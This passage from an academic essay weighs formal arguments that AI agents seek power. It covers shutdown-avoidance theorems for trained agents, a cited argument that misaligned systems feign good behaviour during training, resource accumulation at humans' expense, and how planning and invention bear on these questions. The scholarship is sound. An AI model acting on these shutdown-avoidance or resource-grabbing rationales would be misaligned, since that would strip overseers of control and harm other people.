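Retargetability also depends on what the agent can discover. Turner and Tadepalli explain that DQN, an early deep-learning system for Atari games, never learns to leave the first room under any reward weights, so shuffling the weights cannot make it leave. Go-Explore, a later system that explores the temple more thoroughly, is probably much more retargetable. They speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable and so show stronger power-seeking tendencies. By the same reasoning, changing an agent's goal cannot make it use a machine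 it is unable to invent.

### Goals that training leaves open

An agent's goal usually comes from training, which rules out many reward functions. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Training does not directly constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so shuffling those rewards always gives another goal that fits the training.

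They then put the agent in an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or do something else. They assume that all rewards are zero or more, that the agent can't return to any state from training, and that its goal is drawn uniformly at random from those consistent with its training. If shutting down is best, its reward must be higher than that of any state the agent could revisit often enough. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of those states makes it better to stay on. With n such states there are n swaps, so by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

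"Often enough" means that the expected discounted number of visits is greater than one. If an agent takes k steps to reach a place and then stays there, that number is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). It is greater than one for places up to 22 steps away when γ = 0.9, and up to 459 steps away when γ = 0.99. A machine that takes 100 steps to build would therefore add to the majority only for the agent with γ = 0.99.

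This result still holds when new outcomes are added, because it compares any number of other places with a single shutdown state. If nine places qualify, at least 90% of goals favour avoiding shutdown. If the agent can also build 90 more without losing any of the nine, the guarantee rises to 99%. But the theorem doesn't predict that the agent will build any of them, since it could also avoid shutdown by staying in one place forever.

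The random draw is the weakest assumption. Krakovna and Kramar illustrate the set of possible goals with CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In training the coin was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit the training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned the wrong goal, but it pursued that goal consistently in levels it had never seen. Assigning rewards to those levels at random would almost never produce such consistent behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also observes that Krakovna and Kramar replace the idealisation that agents are optimal with another about how goals fit their training.

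### Resources in fixed regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem describes agents that take resources from regions they don't care about to do better elsewhere. It relies less on counting goals, but Tarsney objects that it depends on particular rules for how regions change and how resources at one step produce more at the next, which limits its support for a general claim about power.

The number of possible outcomes matters less here than those rules. If the agent invents a new kind of building for a region it cares about, it still has reason to take materials from the other regions if they are useful for that building. But an invention can also remove that reason. If an agent wants only one warm room and discovers how to heat it forever with sunlight, more fuel from elsewhere won't help it. The theorem is still true as a conditional statement, but it no longer predicts that this agent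 will take anything.

### What shuffled goals say about a real agent

Thorstad argues that facts about shuffled goals don't tell us how an actual agent will behave. In Turner and colleagues' eight-state example, he imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts down. Swapping the values of shutdown and a state on the right gives an agent that goes right, but the original agent still acts on its own values.

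Thorstad considers the reply that the original agent was lucky, since slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other goals. He rejects this with his example of the old lady, whom he could help or rob, and adds that a longer list of crimes would change nothing. If he could also blackmail or murder her, three quarters of the shuffles would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to have become a criminal. The problem gets worse as the list grows, because adding 96 more crimes would raise the share to 99% without changing him.

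One reply is that shuffles can describe our ignorance of an agent's goals, even if they don't describe how it got them. Tarsney uses them this way. He adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. But he offers no argument that real agents' goals are close to random, and we usually know something about how developers trained a system.

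Krakovna and Kramar's approach supports a better reply, because they shuffle only the rewards that training did not determine. Thorstad learned about robbery growing up, so he would recognise a new method of robbing people as robbery. But his upbringing may not have settled every question an invention could raise, such as whether a perfect copy of a person counts as that person. The further an agent moves from its training, the more such questions it will meet. Shuffling is a reasonable way to represent uncertainty about the answers to these questions, but not about answers the agent can work out from what it learned.

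Another reply is that training might favour harmful goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with misaligned goals might behave well in training because it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Behaving well would earn high reward, which would reinforce the misaligned goals. If so, good results in training wouldn't show that the system had good values. Thorstad says the shuffles lack this kind of argument about training. But the argument doesn't use the shuffles, so it would support a prediction of power-seeking without defending the theorems.

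Thorstad's objection doesn't affect the basic argument for inclusion, which holds for each goal separately. An agent that gains an option and loses nothing is at least as well off by its own goal. If the agent must give something up to invent the option, we need to know more about that goal to predict whether it will do so. The table lists which parts of each result still hold when the set of outcomes grows.

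| Result | Assumption about outcomes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Tarsney: inclusion | A finite list; the larger position keeps every old lottery | A free invention that removes nothing leaves any agent at least as well off |
| Tarsney: interiority | Even the weaker position leaves some chance of every outcome | At best inclusion, if only one position can produce the new outcome |
| Tarsney: permuted inclusion | Random goals treat old and new outcomes alike | At least even odds for the larger position, until additions make the other one larger |
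| Tarsney: permuted interiority | As for interiority, after relabelling | At best permuted inclusion, if the weaker position rules out a new outcome |
| Tarsney: no complete ranking | A finite list of at least three outcomes | The whole result, for any finite length |
| Tarsney: absolute power | The agent can bring about everything on the list | Control over the old outcomes only, until the agent can produce the new ones |
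| Gallow: more later choices | A finite set of worlds with independent values | A bias towards whichever act now leads to more choices |
| Turner and Tadepalli: retargetability | Settings that a modeller can shuffle; the environment need not be finite | The majority, if the settings stay the same and the shuffles still change the choice |
| Krakovna and Kramar: goals that fit training | A finite set of states, with unconstrained rewards in unseen ones | A majority against shutdown, which grows with the places the agent can revisit |
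| Benson-Tilsen and Soares: resources | Fixed regions, each with a fixed set of states | A reason to take resources, as long as they are useful elsewhere |

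## How can an agent plan for options it cannot yet describe?

An agent can't value a pump it has never thought of, but it can expect to think of something, and it can keep timber and tools in case they become useful. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, doesn't easily represent this kind of planning. To apply it, an agent lists the acts open to it, the states the world might be in, and the outcome of each act in each state. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of its state. The agent can't calculate an expected utility for an act missing from its list, and a missing state adds nothing to any act's sum.

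According to Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, von Neumann and Morgenstern's version of expected utility theory took the probabilities as given. Savage's later version let them depend on the agent's beliefs, but still took the states and outcomes as given. Steele and Stefánsson want the states and outcomes to depend on the agent too. They count an agent as unaware of a possibility if it can't factor that possibility into its decision without further evidence or reflection, whether it lacks the concept or has just forgotten.

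### Searching for an unknown action

In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) let an agent search for actions it doesn't know about. Their model is a Markov decision process in which the agent starts out aware of only some of the states and actions, and can take only the actions it knows. One of these is a special explore action, which leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action. In chess, exploring means thinking, which takes time and sometimes turns up a good move. Unknown states cause less trouble than unknown actions, because an agent can discover states by trying the actions it knows.

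The discovery function D(j, t) gives the probability that attempt number t reveals a new action, when j actions remain to be found and all earlier attempts have failed. How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone rules out one place after another, so D rises. If each attempt is an independent random test, D stays constant. With each failure, a mathematician looking for a proof may become more doubtful that one exists, so D falls. Halpern and colleagues assume that having more actions left to find never makes discovery harder, so the hardest case is when only one remains and the probability is D(1, t).

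They ask when an agent can learn to play near-optimally. This means that for any margin ε and any failure probability δ, the agent eventually earns an average reward within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. "Best possible" here includes the actions it didn't know about at the start. The answer depends on the sum

D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) + …

If the sum is infinite, an algorithm called URMAX learns to play near-optimally. No algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play if the sum is finite, no single attempt is certain to succeed, and an undiscovered action could improve on the known ones.

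The sum matters because the chance that the first t attempts all fail is

(1 − D(1,1)) × (1 − D(1,2)) × … × (1 − D(1,t)).

Since 1 − x is at most e^(−x), this product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first t terms. The chance of failure falls to zero if the sum grows without limit, and levels off above zero if the sum is finite.

Take D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1), so that the chances of success are 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second and 1/4 on the third. The chance that t attempts all fail is

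1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1),

which falls to zero. The agent is certain to find the action in the end, although the average number of attempts it needs is infinite.

Now let D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², so that the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance that the first t attempts all fail is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which falls towards 1/2 as t grows but always stays above it. Even an agent that searches forever therefore has only a 1/2 chance of finding the action.

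The two agents should also draw different conclusions from failure. After 100 failed attempts, the first agent still has about an even chance of success within the next 100. The second has about a 1% chance of ever succeeding.

The table shows the chance that the agent still hasn't found the action. It adds a constant discovery function and one that falls slightly faster than 1/(t + 1).

| D(1, t) | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 10,000 | In the end |
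|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 90% | 37% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1 − (1 + ln t)/(1 + ln(t + 1)) | 29% | 18% | 10% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.005% | 50% |

In the third row, the agent is certain to succeed eventually, but it needs about 8,100 attempts to bring the chance of failure down to 10% and about 10^43 to bring it down to 1%. Halpern and colleagues show that the time needed grows no faster than a power of 1/δ if the sum of the first T terms grows at least as fast as a multiple of ln T. The first two rows meet this condition. In the third row, the sum grows only like ln(ln T), so the time needed is exponential in 1/δ.

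The impossibility result holds even for an agent that knows how many actions there are and how much reward the best one gives. Similarly, a mathematician may know exactly how valuable a proof of a famous conjecture would be and still have no idea how to prove it.

### When to stop searching

URMAX treats any action the agent hasn't tried often enough as though it paid the highest possible reward, so the agent keeps trying it. It treats exploring the same way, but the agent stops exploring in a state once the sum of the D(1, t) there reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is its current guess at the number of states. With ten states and δ = 0.05, this takes 669 attempts if D is always 1/100 and about 1,220 if D is 1/(t + 1). The agent starts with low guesses for the number of states, the number of actions and the highest reward, and keeps raising them.

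This rule requires the agent to know D, the chance of discovering an action it can't yet describe. Halpern and colleagues interpret D as the agent's own estimate. If an agent believes that D is 1/(t + 1) when it is really 1/(t + 1)², it will give up after about 1,220 attempts, nearly certain that nothing is left to find. But if there was an action to find, the agent would have missed it about half the time.

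The rule can also fail if having more actions left to find makes each one harder to find. In another of their examples, the chance of discovery is 1/(t + j) on the t-th try since the last discovery, with j actions left to find, and the best action's reward grows with the total number of actions. If 900 actions remain, an agent has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row. It therefore can't conclude from 100 failures that it has found nearly everything, and if it stops, it may get a tiny fraction of the reward it could have. An agent that knows an upper limit on the number of actions can avoid this problem, but an inventor in a world with no final list of options has no such limit.

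The theorem also does not establish whether the search is worthwhile. It concerns average reward over an unlimited future, which a million wasted steps would not change, though they would reduce a discounted return. Suppose a known action earns 1 per step, exploring earns nothing, and each attempt has a 1% chance of revealing a better action. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 should search if the better action would earn just over 2 per step. With γ = 0.9, the better action would have to earn more than 12.

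### A robot learns to walk

In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) tested URMAX on a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joint motors. The robot had to get from the centre of an arena to its edge, 5 metres away. Each action was a sequence of four sets of joint positions lasting about half a second, and it counted as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall over. With two positions for each of six leg joints, there were about 17 million sequences, and with three there were about 282 billion.

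Each setting had a single 24-hour trial. The robot found 131 useful actions with two positions per joint and 89 with three, although the paper's text says the number rose. Its best gait moved it 0.043 metres per action with two positions and 0.068 with three. In a third trial, a human expert gave the robot hints, such as that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. It then found 180 useful actions, and its best gait moved it 0.084 metres per action. The robot did worse with bad hints than with none. In 24 hours, random sequences of actions produced no stable gait, and a search that kept repeating one useful action found only one gait, which was very slow.

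The robot's designers had fixed the joint positions and the length of each action, which defined every candidate gait in advance. The best gait went backwards, which suggests that the designers had not planned it, but the robot was unaware only of which candidates were useful. An inventor may have no predefined set of candidates to search.

### Missing variables

An agent can also be unaware of some of the variables that describe a state. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) studies agents that begin with only a few of the variables and actions they need. An expert who knows the complete model watches the agent and sometimes comments on its choices.

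In one of their problems, a robot has to fetch coffee for its owner, preferably without getting wet. At first it knows only one action, moving, and one variable, whether the owner has coffee. The expert can introduce an unknown action by saying that it would have been better than what the robot just did. The robot discovers unknown variables through contradictions. If the expert recommends fetching the umbrella on one occasion and advises against it on another, and the two situations look identical to the robot, it can infer that its description leaves something out. It can then ask what differed and learn about rain. The robot can make a similar inference when it gets different rewards in states that look the same.

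Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's shortfall from the best policy eventually drops to the level the expert tolerates, provided that every variable matters to that policy. Their agents came close to the best policy in the coffee problem, which has 256 combinations of states and actions, and in a factory problem with 774,144. When the expert was more tolerant, the coffee robot typically never learned about the umbrella, because its policy was already good enough for the expert.

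The proof assumes that the expert is cooperative and never wrong. Nobody could be such an expert on an invention that nobody has thought of. But an agent doesn't need an expert to notice the contradictions in its own observations, so it can learn that a variable is missing before it knows which one.

### Choosing between menus

Economists have studied agents that must choose what to keep before they know what they will need. In 1979 David Kreps considered an agent that first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. The agent has a preference for flexibility if it sometimes prefers a menu with an extra item to both the original menu and the extra item alone. For example, it may want to own a boat and a cart even though it will use only one.

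Kreps showed that two conditions on the agent's ranking of menus are enough to represent it with a set of states. A larger menu must never be worse than a smaller one that it contains. And if adding a loom to a menu makes no difference, adding the loom must still make no difference after the menu has gained other items. The value of a menu M is then

V(M) = Σ_s max_{x in M} u(x, s),

where u(x, s) is the value of item x in state s. The agent acts as if it will learn the state and then take the best item on the menu. Nobody has to list the states beforehand, because they come from the agent's choices. Kreps returned to this idea in 1992 as a way to model unforeseen contingencies.

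The states in Kreps's representation aren't unique. Suppose an agent is choosing between menus made up of a boat, a cart and a loom. It always prefers a menu with more items, and is indifferent between menus of the same size. It might have three states in mind, with a different item being the only useful one in each. But six states, one for each way to rank the items, would produce the same ranking of menus. In 2001 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini solved this problem by letting menus contain lotteries, such as a coin toss between the boat and the cart. How an agent trades off probabilities reveals more about its possible later preferences, and under their axioms there is essentially only one set of relevant states. Their axioms also allow an agent to prefer a smaller menu, for instance because it expects to be tempted by something on the larger one.

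The menus in these models contain only things the agent can already name, so they can include timber but not an undiscovered invention. The undiscovered uses of timber can still be part of the states. An agent that wants to keep timber as well as a boat acts as if timber will be more useful than the boat in some state, even if it can't say which. These theorems describe agents that already have such preferences and give no reason to have them. They also don't distinguish an agent that expects surprises from one that is merely unsure which familiar situation it will face.

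Steele and Stefánsson describe a test, proposed by Evan Piermont in 2017, for whether an agent expects to think of something new. The agent can choose among contingent plans, such as "build a boat if the river floods, and otherwise a cart". If every plan it can conceive of is available, ordinary uncertainty gives it no reason to wait, because a plan can already specify what to do in each case. If it would still give something up to postpone the choice, it must expect to think of something that its plans leave out.

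### Beliefs after a discovery

When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it has to find room for it among its probabilities. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that they call reverse Bayesianism. In the version that Steele and Stefánsson discuss, if A and B are mutually exclusive and both had positive probability before, their ratio should stay the same:

P⁺(A)/P⁺(B) = P(A)/P(B),

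where P is the agent's probability before its awareness grew and P⁺ is the probability afterwards. Suppose an agent thinks a sealed tin contains paint with a probability of 0.6 and varnish with 0.4. It then realises that the tin might contain glue, and gives this a probability of 0.1. The rule tells it to lower the others to 0.54 and 0.36. It doesn't say how likely the glue should be.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that this rule isn't a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can be evidence about old ones. In one of their examples, your partner tells you she will be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning your surprise party. You then reasonably lower the probability of an affair relative to that of their being just warm friends. Defenders of the rule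 might reply that the old propositions have changed their meaning, but Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc. They accept that the rule may hold in the more restricted models for which its defenders proposed it.

How the agent learns of a possibility can also matter. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) observes that becoming aware of something is often informative in itself, and separates the growth in awareness from the ordinary updating that may accompany it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses the related worry that, in strategic settings, an opponent may have its own reasons for raising a possibility.

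The same objection applies to inventors. An agent may think it is more likely to need extra timber than extra copper. When it first hears of radio, which needs copper wire, it can sensibly reverse that judgement. Reverse Bayesianism is still a useful default. Innes and Lascarides built a similar rule into their agents, which kept the relative probabilities of their old explanations when they discovered a new variable. These agents learned faster than agents that discarded what they had learned.

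### Beliefs before a discovery

Reverse Bayesianism applies only after a discovery, so an agent can't use it to prepare for one. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that Karni and Vierø left out beliefs about becoming aware of something new in their 2013 paper and added them in 2017.

Steele and Stefánsson represent an agent's suspicion that it has left something out by adding an extra state, the "subjective catch-all". The agent uses its experience with similar cases to assign this state a probability and to assign each act a value in it. It can then use expected utility again. Steele and Stefánsson compare this kind of planning to choosing a film festival over an evening at home, partly in the hope of discovering a kind of film one has never heard of.

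In their main example, the unknown is a reason for caution. A policymaker considers solar radiation management, a technique that might reduce climate change but whose effects on a global scale are not yet known. She prefers to use it in every state she can describe, but decides against it because of the catch-all, which covers the states she can't describe. Suppose the states she can describe have a total probability of 0.9, and in them the technique is worth 10 more than doing nothing. If it is worth 100 less in the catch-all, which has the remaining probability of 0.1, its overall advantage is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

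They also argue that an agent's present beliefs should match what it expects to believe once it is more aware. An agent that gives the catch-all a probability of 0.2 may think that this will rise to 0.3 or fall to 0.1 when it learns what the catch-all contains, as long as the average it expects is still 0.2. If it expects a rise on average, it should raise the probability now. If it doesn't, someone can offer it a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. The principle applies only if the agent expects to become more aware and otherwise remain as rational and well informed as before.

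They defend a similar principle for preferences. If an agent expects that greater awareness would make it want timber more than a boat, it should prefer timber now. The agent doesn't need to know what it would do with the timber, only that it would probably find a use for it.

### Reasons to keep general-purpose means

Suppose an agent can use its timber now to build a boat worth 1, or keep the timber for a season. Waiting costs c. With probability q, the agent discovers another use for the timber, worth V, and if that turns out to be worse than the boat, it can still build the boat. Waiting is better if

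q × E[max(V − 1, 0)] > c.

If q is 0.1 and the discovery is certain to be worth 3, the agent should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 in value. If the discovery is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6, its average value is the same, but the agent should be willing to give up as much as 0.25, because it can ignore a worthless discovery and still gain from a valuable one. So a rational agent can have a reason to keep means for purposes it can't yet describe, and the same calculation can justify acquiring more of them.

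The calculation assumes that the new use would need timber and that a boat wouldn't do. If a finished boat could also serve some undiscovered purpose, such as being turned into a houseboat, only the difference between the two chances of being useful matters. Suppose half of the possible discoveries worth 3 need timber and a fifth need a boat. Keeping the timber is then worth 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2) × 2 = 0.06. An agent with no idea which of the two is more likely to be useful has no reason to wait. The case for general-purpose means therefore depends on evidence that things like energy, money and raw materials have been useful for many past inventions and will be for future ones. Merely being unaware of something doesn't give the agent this evidence.

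The agent must also be able to turn down what it discovers. It can turn down a new use for timber, but not a side effect that nobody foresaw. If keeping the timber also exposes the agent to unforeseen losses averaging 0.25, it no longer has a reason to wait in any of these examples. This is why unknown possibilities can be a reason to keep timber and also a reason against using an untested technology.

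The reason can weaken as the search goes on. If the chance of discovery falls like 1/(t + 1)², an agent that has found nothing in 100 attempts should probably build the boat. If it falls like 1/(t + 1), a patient agent may have reason to keep searching and save its timber for a very long time. It would then also have a reason to avoid shutdown, which would end the search.

An agent can lose an option by making a commitment, just as it can by using up timber. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* considers advanced AI systems that commit to a policy early, perhaps under pressure from rivals, and later become aware of a possibility that would have changed their choice. It proposes that such agents revise their prior beliefs when they become aware of new possibilities, then use the revised beliefs to reconsider the commitment. This lets agents adapt their plans to discoveries,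 but it makes the original commitment less reliable for anyone counting on it.

Like the agent that wants only one warm room, an agent that wants only to cross the river once gains nothing by waiting if the boat is certain to get it across.

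## Does inventing technology serve most goals, and at whose expense?

Bostrom listed better technology among the means that would help with a wide range of final goals. Gallow doubts that it belongs on the list. In a draft he posted online for comment, he concluded that if a superintelligent agent's desires are random, we shouldn't think it more likely than not to pursue technological innovation. A commenter replied that none of his models contained anything like an invention, and sketched a model that did.

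### A million edits

In the commenter's model, the world is a list of 1,000 numbers, and the agent has a million steps to change them. The agent can make small edits or work on technology that makes its later edits more effective. The commenter thought it clear that for the vast majority of random goals, the agent should improve its technology early and use it afterwards.

Gallow answered that he wasn't confident about this case, but that his result about single choices also covers complete plans, so a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of two given plans. The two biases he described, towards more later choices and towards leaving less to chance, might oppose each other here, and he had no idea which would be larger.

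The commenter then compared a plan of a million small edits with a plan of one improvement in technology followed by 999,999 larger edits. A random agent is equally likely to prefer either, but that doesn't determine how often the best of all plans begins with the improvement. In Gallow's own game with ten prizes, for example, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but nine of the ten plans begin with waiting.

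To rule out both biases, the commenter removed chance from the model and kept the number of actions fixed. An edit raises or lowers one number by 0.01, or by 0.1 after the improvement. So the agent has 2,000 possible edits at every step, plus the improvement. In this version, Gallow's assumptions give no bias towards technology, because he gives every complete history its own independent value and every first action begins equally many histories. The improvement is therefore the best first step for one goal in 2,001, the same as each edit.

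The commenter gets a different answer by assuming that similar worlds have similar values. Other readers of the draft also objected to Gallow's assumption that values are independent, because worlds share features. The commenter's model draws goals from a Gaussian process, a method for generating random functions that can be set to change gradually. If values change gradually, it matters how much the agent can change the world. A million small edits can shift a single number by 10,000 at most, while the improvement lets the agent shift it by almost 100,000.

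Whether a new tool serves most goals depends on how those goals are distributed, as a small example shows. A dial stands at 0, and an agent has three moves. It can turn the dial by hand, one unit per move in either direction, or use the first move to fit a lever and then turn the dial ten units per move. It can finish at −3, −1, 1 or 3 by hand, and at −20, 0 or 20 with the lever. If each position has an independent random value, the lever is better for only three goals in seven. If the agent instead wants the dial as close as possible to a target that is equally likely to be anywhere within 100 units of 0, the lever is better for 89% of goals. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere within 10 units of 0, the lever is better for 5%.

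Gallow is right that his assumptions produce no general bias towards invention, and the commenter is right that those assumptions leave out what makes an invention useful. Neither shows that technology serves most goals. The commenter wrote that the best plans "could" almost all begin with the improvement and conceded that this depends a little on the distribution of goals, but for the dial it depends a great deal.

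### When does an invention pay?

The commenter's agent has a million steps to make up for the one it spends on technology. An agent that discounts the future may not wait that long. Suppose it produces 1 unit of output at every step and values each unit equally. It can stop work for one step to invent a machine that multiplies all its later output by m. With a discount factor of γ, carrying on without the machine is worth

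1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

and inventing the machine first is worth

0 + γm + γ²m + … = γm/(1 − γ).

The invention is worth building if γm is greater than 1. With γ = 0.9, a machine that raises output by 20% is worth building, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, but one that raises output by 10% isn't, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. For an agent with γ = 0.99, either machine is worth building.

If inventing the machine takes d steps, the condition becomes γ^d × m > 1. At γ = 0.9, ten steps of work are worthwhile only if output then nearly triples. An attempt can be worthwhile even when it will probably fail. For example, a one-step attempt to triple output is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 5.6%.

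Some agents will be able to invent repeatedly. If every invention multiplies output by the same m, and γm is greater than 1, one more step of inventing is always better than starting work, so an agent that follows this reasoning never produces anything. Suppose instead that each invention helps less than the last. The first doubles output, the next multiplies it by 1 + 1/2, the next by 1 + 1/3, and so on. An agent with γ = 0.9 should then invent eight times before producing 9 units per step, which is worth 3.9 times as much as starting work at once. An agent with γ = 0.99 should invent 98 times, which is worth 37 times as much as starting work at once.

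This assumes the agent wants as much output as it can get. If it has no use for more than 1 unit per step, no machine is worth a step of lost work, however patient the agent is. If it can use up to 1.1 units, m is effectively capped at 1.1, which is too low to justify the lost step at γ = 0.9. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It should invent something only if the invention saves more time than it takes to develop, and no invention will do that for a short trip to the shop. Invention also can't serve an agent that wants a chair made with the tools of 1700, a forest left as it is, or its own immediate shutdown.

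### One crafting table

The investment model doesn't show how common such goals are, but we can at least count them in a computer game with a written list of achievements. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to the building game Minecraft. The player looks for food and water, fights off monsters, collects materials and makes tools. There are 22 achievements, such as drinking water, defeating a zombie and collecting a diamond.

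One achievement is to place a crafting table, which takes wood. If each of the other 21 achievements were the only goal of a different agent, twelve of those agents would need a table. Six of them have to stand near one to make their pickaxe or sword from wood, stone or iron. The other six need a pickaxe first. Collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe, placing a stone or building a furnace requires stone, and collecting coal, iron or diamonds also requires a pickaxe. The nine agents that don't need a table have the goals of drinking, collecting wood, collecting a sapling, planting it, eating its fruit, eating a cow, defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton, and waking up after a sleep.

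So the table serves 12 of 21 goals, or 57%. If the designer added three achievements that don't need a table, such as climbing a hill, the share would fall to half, and if the designer added 99, it would fall to 10%. Adding nine new objects to make at the table would instead raise it to 70%. Hafner expected that Crafter might need new items and achievements, and *Craftax* (2024) later extended it with elements inspired by the older dungeon game NetHack. Adding goals can change whether the table serves most of them, though a diamond still requires it.

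The count also depends on which invention we choose. According to *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the achievements form a hierarchy up to eight levels deep, with the diamond at the bottom. The table shows how many of the other 21 achievements require each step toward the diamond.

| Means | Achievements that need it | Share of 21 | Share after 99 unrelated additions |
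|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 13 | 62% | 11% |
| Crafting table | 12 | 57% | 10% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 10 | 48% | 8% |
| Stone pickaxe | 4 | 19% | 3% |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 5% | 1% |

The most advanced tool serves the fewest goals. If real technology is like this, the claim that most goals favour invention is more plausible for basic tools than for specialised ones. But some real inventions, such as computers, are both advanced and general.

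The table is more useful than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, a tool can make an achievement easier even when it isn't required. For instance, a sleeping player is safer from zombies in a cave closed off with stones, and collecting stones requires a pickaxe. Second, a goal can have several parts. An agent that wants two of the 21 achievements, picked at random, needs a table in 83% of cases, and one that wants three needs it in 94%. Even with 99 unrelated additions to the list, an agent that wants seven random items is slightly more likely than not to need a table. Hafner's own scoring gives the player a point for each achievement, and a player that never builds a table can get at most 9 of the 22. Invention is therefore much more likely to serve an agent that wants many different things than an agent that wants one.

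### How fast can inventions multiply?

In Crafter, the designer decided what each tool leads to. Models of combinatorial invention instead treat every invention as a possible ingredient of others. They suggest how the multiplier m in the investment model might change as inventions accumulate.

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of pairs of older ones. Ten ideas make 45 pairs. If every pair worked, there would be 55 ideas after one round, and these would make 1,485 pairs. But turning a promising pair into something usable takes resources. In Weitzman's model, those resources eventually limit growth, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the capacity to develop them. An economy that starts with the same ten ideas but can develop only 20 pairs a year will have 50 ideas after two years.

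Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak built a computer model of invention in 2006. Their program combined simple logic circuits into new ones and kept a new circuit as a building block if it met one of a set of needs. The program produced complicated circuits, but only after simpler ones had met simpler needs. The model is limited because Arthur and Polak decided beforehand what counted as useful, much as a modeller decides which states get a reward.

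The theory of the adjacent possible has no list of needs. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *Biocosmology*, give its equation as

M_{t+1} = M_t(1 − μ) + Σ_i α_i × C(M_t, i),

where the sum runs from i = 2 to M_t. M_t is the number of different things that exist at step t, and μ is the share of them that disappears at each step. C(M_t, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from M_t, and α_i is the share of those combinations that yields something new. Larger combinations are harder to make work, so α_i falls as i rises.

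If every combination works and nothing disappears, M things become 2^M − 1 in one step. Two things become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 1.7 × 10^38. Cortês and colleagues note that nothing in nature grows like this, so the success rates must be tiny. Smaller rates delay the explosive growth but don't prevent it. If one combination in a thousand works, whatever its size, ten things become 11, then 13, then 22, then about 3,285, and the next number has almost a thousand digits.

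*The TAP equation* (2022), a companion paper, calls this sudden rise "blow-up". With separate time steps, the number is always finite, however large. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) treats time as continuous and finds a date at which the number becomes infinite. In the simplest version, the wait until that date is

2^(−M₀)/(k ln 2),

where M₀ is the number of things at the start and k is the rate at which combinations succeed. Each extra thing at the start halves the wait. With k at one in a million, ten things take about 1,400 steps to reach the explosion, and twenty take less than two. An agent that cares about the later stages therefore has a strong reason to invent early, even if its first inventions are worth little in themselves.

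Cortês and colleagues find a critical extinction rate μ above which the stock dies out instead of exploding. With ten things and a success rate of one in a thousand, the stock grows only if fewer than about 10% of them disappear per step, but with twenty things it grows at any extinction rate. *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (2023) adds space to the model, so that innovation spreads in waves. These waves interfere with one another and can either keep invention going or let it die out.

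Cortês and colleagues cite the history of human tools as evidence for the equation. The number of kinds of tools grew from about a dozen to only a few hundred between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago, long before the recent rapid growth. The equation produces a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, but so do many others, so the shape of the record is weak evidence for this one.

The numbers are also easy to overinterpret, because the equation counts things regardless of their value. If each thing has an independent value from an exponential distribution with mean 1, going from 127 things to 1.7 × 10^38 raises the expected best from 5.4 to 89. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, it raises the expected best by less than 1%. Nobody could build that many things either. If each weighed a millionth of a gram, together they would weigh as much as 28,000 Earths. Most of them could exist only as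 designs, which any number of agents can use at once, whereas copper that one agent is using is unavailable to the others.

### Resources that other people want

Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment, but they say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking disempowers others. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), argues informally that optimal policies probably tend to seek nearly all the available resources. Because resources are finite and humans want them for purposes that most reward functions don't share, decisions that are optimal for the agent will tend to conflict with human interests.

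An inventor can change which resources are available. One who finds a cheap way to collect sunlight in a desert gains energy that nobody else was using. But inventions can also create conflicts. Nobody competed for radio frequencies before there were radios. A farmer who invents a better pump and uses it on a shared aquifer may leave the neighbours' wells dry without touching anything they own.

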